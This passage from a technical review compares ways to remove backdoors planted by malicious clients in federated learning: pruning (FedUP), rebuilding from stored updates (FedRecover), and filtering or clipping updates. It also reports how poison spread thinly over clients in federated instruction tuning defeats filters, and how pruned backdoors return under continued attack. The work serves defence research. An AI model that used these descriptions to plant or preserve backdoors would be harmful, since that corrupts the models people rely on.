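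The nearest thing to a direct test comes from Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, a method that prunes the model after the server has identified the attackers. It needs only the clients' models from the latest round. The server averages the malicious models and the honest models separately, then gives each weight *j* the score

$$s_j=(\bar w_j^{\text{mal}}-\bar w_j^{\text{hon}})^2\,w_j$$

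where $w_j$ is the weight's value in the shared model before that round. It takes the average of the honest models and sets the weights with the highest scores in each layer to zero. The honest clients then train for a few more rounds. (As printed, the score is negative whenever $w_j$ is negative, so large negative weights would come last. The formula probably needs the absolute value of $w_j$.)

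Romandini and colleagues tested FedUP on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network and between 5 and 20 clients, of whom 30% to 45% were malicious. The model gave the attacker's answer on 73% to 93% of the poisoned data before the repair and on 2% to 5% afterwards, which was within one percentage point of the rate for a model retrained from scratch. Clean accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. The repair took one to three extra rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining.

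These results are impressive, but they use the pruning rate that worked best in each setting, which a defender without the trigger couldn't identify. Romandini and colleagues also propose a formula that sets the rate from the similarity of the clients' models, which would make the pruning adaptive. They say the formula gives a rate of about 10% for evenly distributed data, but with their own settings it gives 13.7%.

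The FedUP paper describes FedRecover but compares FedUP with two other methods. One of them, FedEraser, also rebuilds a model from stored updates, so this is the closest published comparison between pruning and rebuilding. The test removed one of ten honest clients, not an attacker. Both methods ended with 56% test accuracy. FedEraser took 20 rounds and 54 MB of storage, while FedUP took 3 rounds and 2.7 MB.

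These results can't be used to rank FedUP and FedRecover. FedRecover's main backdoor results come from tasks such as MNIST, with 100 clients who each trained on one small batch per round. FedUP's come from CIFAR-10, with at most 20 clients who each made three passes over their data. A fair test would train one backdoored model, save all the updates, give each remedy what it needs, and compare both results with a model trained by the same clients without an attack.

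### A few culprits caught early

Suppose a server plans 2,000 rounds of training with 100 clients and discovers in round 40 that three of them are malicious. The simplest choice is to exclude them and start again, which means repeating 40 rounds. FedRecover with its default settings would still need 26 exact rounds, saving only 14. Continuing from the current model would be riskier, because backdoors in tests by Dao and colleagues sometimes outlasted the attack by hundreds of rounds.

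The server should also keep filtering or limiting updates in case there are other attackers. Filters work best when there are few attackers and the honest clients have similar data.

The choice would change if the three clients held most of the examples of some class, as in the test with the digits 7 to 9. Pruning their updates, as DeTrigger does, might then be better than discarding them, if the server is willing to learn from clients it knows to be malicious. The choice would also change if the evidence against the clients were weak. The filter in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) kept the ASR low under six attacks, but in one test with uneven data it rejected five honest clients 83% of the times they took part, and the other honest clients 19% of the time. Clean accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%, too little to reveal the problem. A server should look for other evidence before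 permanently excluding a client that its filter keeps flagging.

### A finished model and an unknown source

If someone finds signs of a backdoor after training but has no list of suspect clients, repairing the model is the only option left. It is too late to discard updates, and rebuilding would include the attackers again.

A server with a few hundred clean examples could try ANP, RNP or FLAIN. FLAIN is the only one of these with results on federated models, and it also needs a copy of the initial weights. With no clean examples, the server could use CLP or ask the clients to rank the neurons. Pruning often fails when the backdoor uses neurons the model needs, so the reason to choose it here is partly that the other options have been ruled out. If the server has clean data and pruning reduces accuracy too much, retraining the shared neurons, for example by adversarial fine-tuning, is a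 reasonable next step.

The poison may also be spread thinly over many clients. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Krum and the FreqFed filter kept the ASR near zero as long as clean clients dominated, but failed against poison spread this way. *ProtegoFed* (2026) also criticises existing defences for addressing only deliberately malicious clients. Even train-from-scratch would fail against thinly spread poison, because the same data would produce the same backdoor. The pruning experiments on federated models didn't test this kind of poisoning.

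Rebuilding could become the better choice if the server has saved the clients' updates. If a method such as FLForensics can trace a triggered input to particular clients, the server can rebuild the model without their updates.

### Many culprits and full records

In the last case, investigators identify 40 of 100 clients as attackers after training, and the server has kept every update. FedRecover was designed for this situation. On MNIST, it removed the backdoor as well as retraining did, with far less work for the clients. Pruning the finished model would make no use of the attackers' identities, which are the most useful information available here.

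Three things could make retraining from scratch the better choice:

- the clients made several passes over their data in each round, in which case FedRecover may be less accurate;
- the clients have fast processors, so that retraining is cheap;
- the model is so large that the server can't store or process the updates.

If the investigators may have missed some attackers, the server should avoid plain averaging whichever method it uses.

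FedUP is an alternative when the attackers were still active in the last round, because it compares their models from that round with the honest clients' models. It is also fast, so it could serve as a temporary repair during a longer rebuild, since Romandini and colleagues point out that the poisoned model is unsafe to use in the meantime.

### Using the remedies together

Pruning may not last if the attackers keep training the model. Take the earlier example with ten clients, where a backdoor needs one weight to reach 1.0. The server prunes the weight to zero, but in every round the malicious client submits an increase of 1.0 while the honest clients' updates add up to −0.05. After averaging, the weight rises by 0.095 per round, and the backdoor is back after 11 rounds. The server could hold the pruned weight at zero, but then the attacker can use the remaining neurons. Wu and colleagues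 saw this kind of relapse during fine-tuning.

FedUP deals with this by excluding the attackers before the recovery rounds. The method depends on this exclusion because later training can change the weights that FedUP sets to zero. Romandini and colleagues found that when the server wrongly accused an honest client, accuracy on that client's data fell by 5 to 15 points. They did not test what happens when the server misses an attacker, who could then retrain the backdoor as described above.

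Combining a filter with limits on each update has better support. *Defending the Edge* argues that even rare detection errors let a backdoor build up over many rounds, so the averaging step should limit the damage when the filter fails. The results from FLAME and *PVBRF-ID* fit this argument. In FLAME, clipping and noise stopped backdoors that the filter had missed.

Researchers have also combined detection with recovery. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) recovers only the rounds that the attackers affected, using the same L-BFGS approximation as FedRecover. On MNIST, with 15% of clients malicious, this took 73% to 74% less processing time than retraining. The reported accuracy of 92.7% doesn't show whether a backdoor would have survived.

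No published experiment seems to cover the full sequence of filtering updates during training, pruning the trained model, and rebuilding it once the malicious clients are identified. FedRecover starts from a fresh model, so pruning the old one first would only make it safer to use during the rebuild. Pruning the rebuilt model makes more sense, as a precaution against attackers the investigators missed, but it would slightly reduce accuracy on clean data even if they had missed none. Cao and colleagues suggest that future attackers may target training, detection and recovery as one system. Testing each defence separately would not reveal such attacks.

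A server that plans to use both filtering and FedRecover should store the updates it rejects as well as those it accepts. If an investigation later clears a rejected client, the server can include that client's updates in the rebuilt model.
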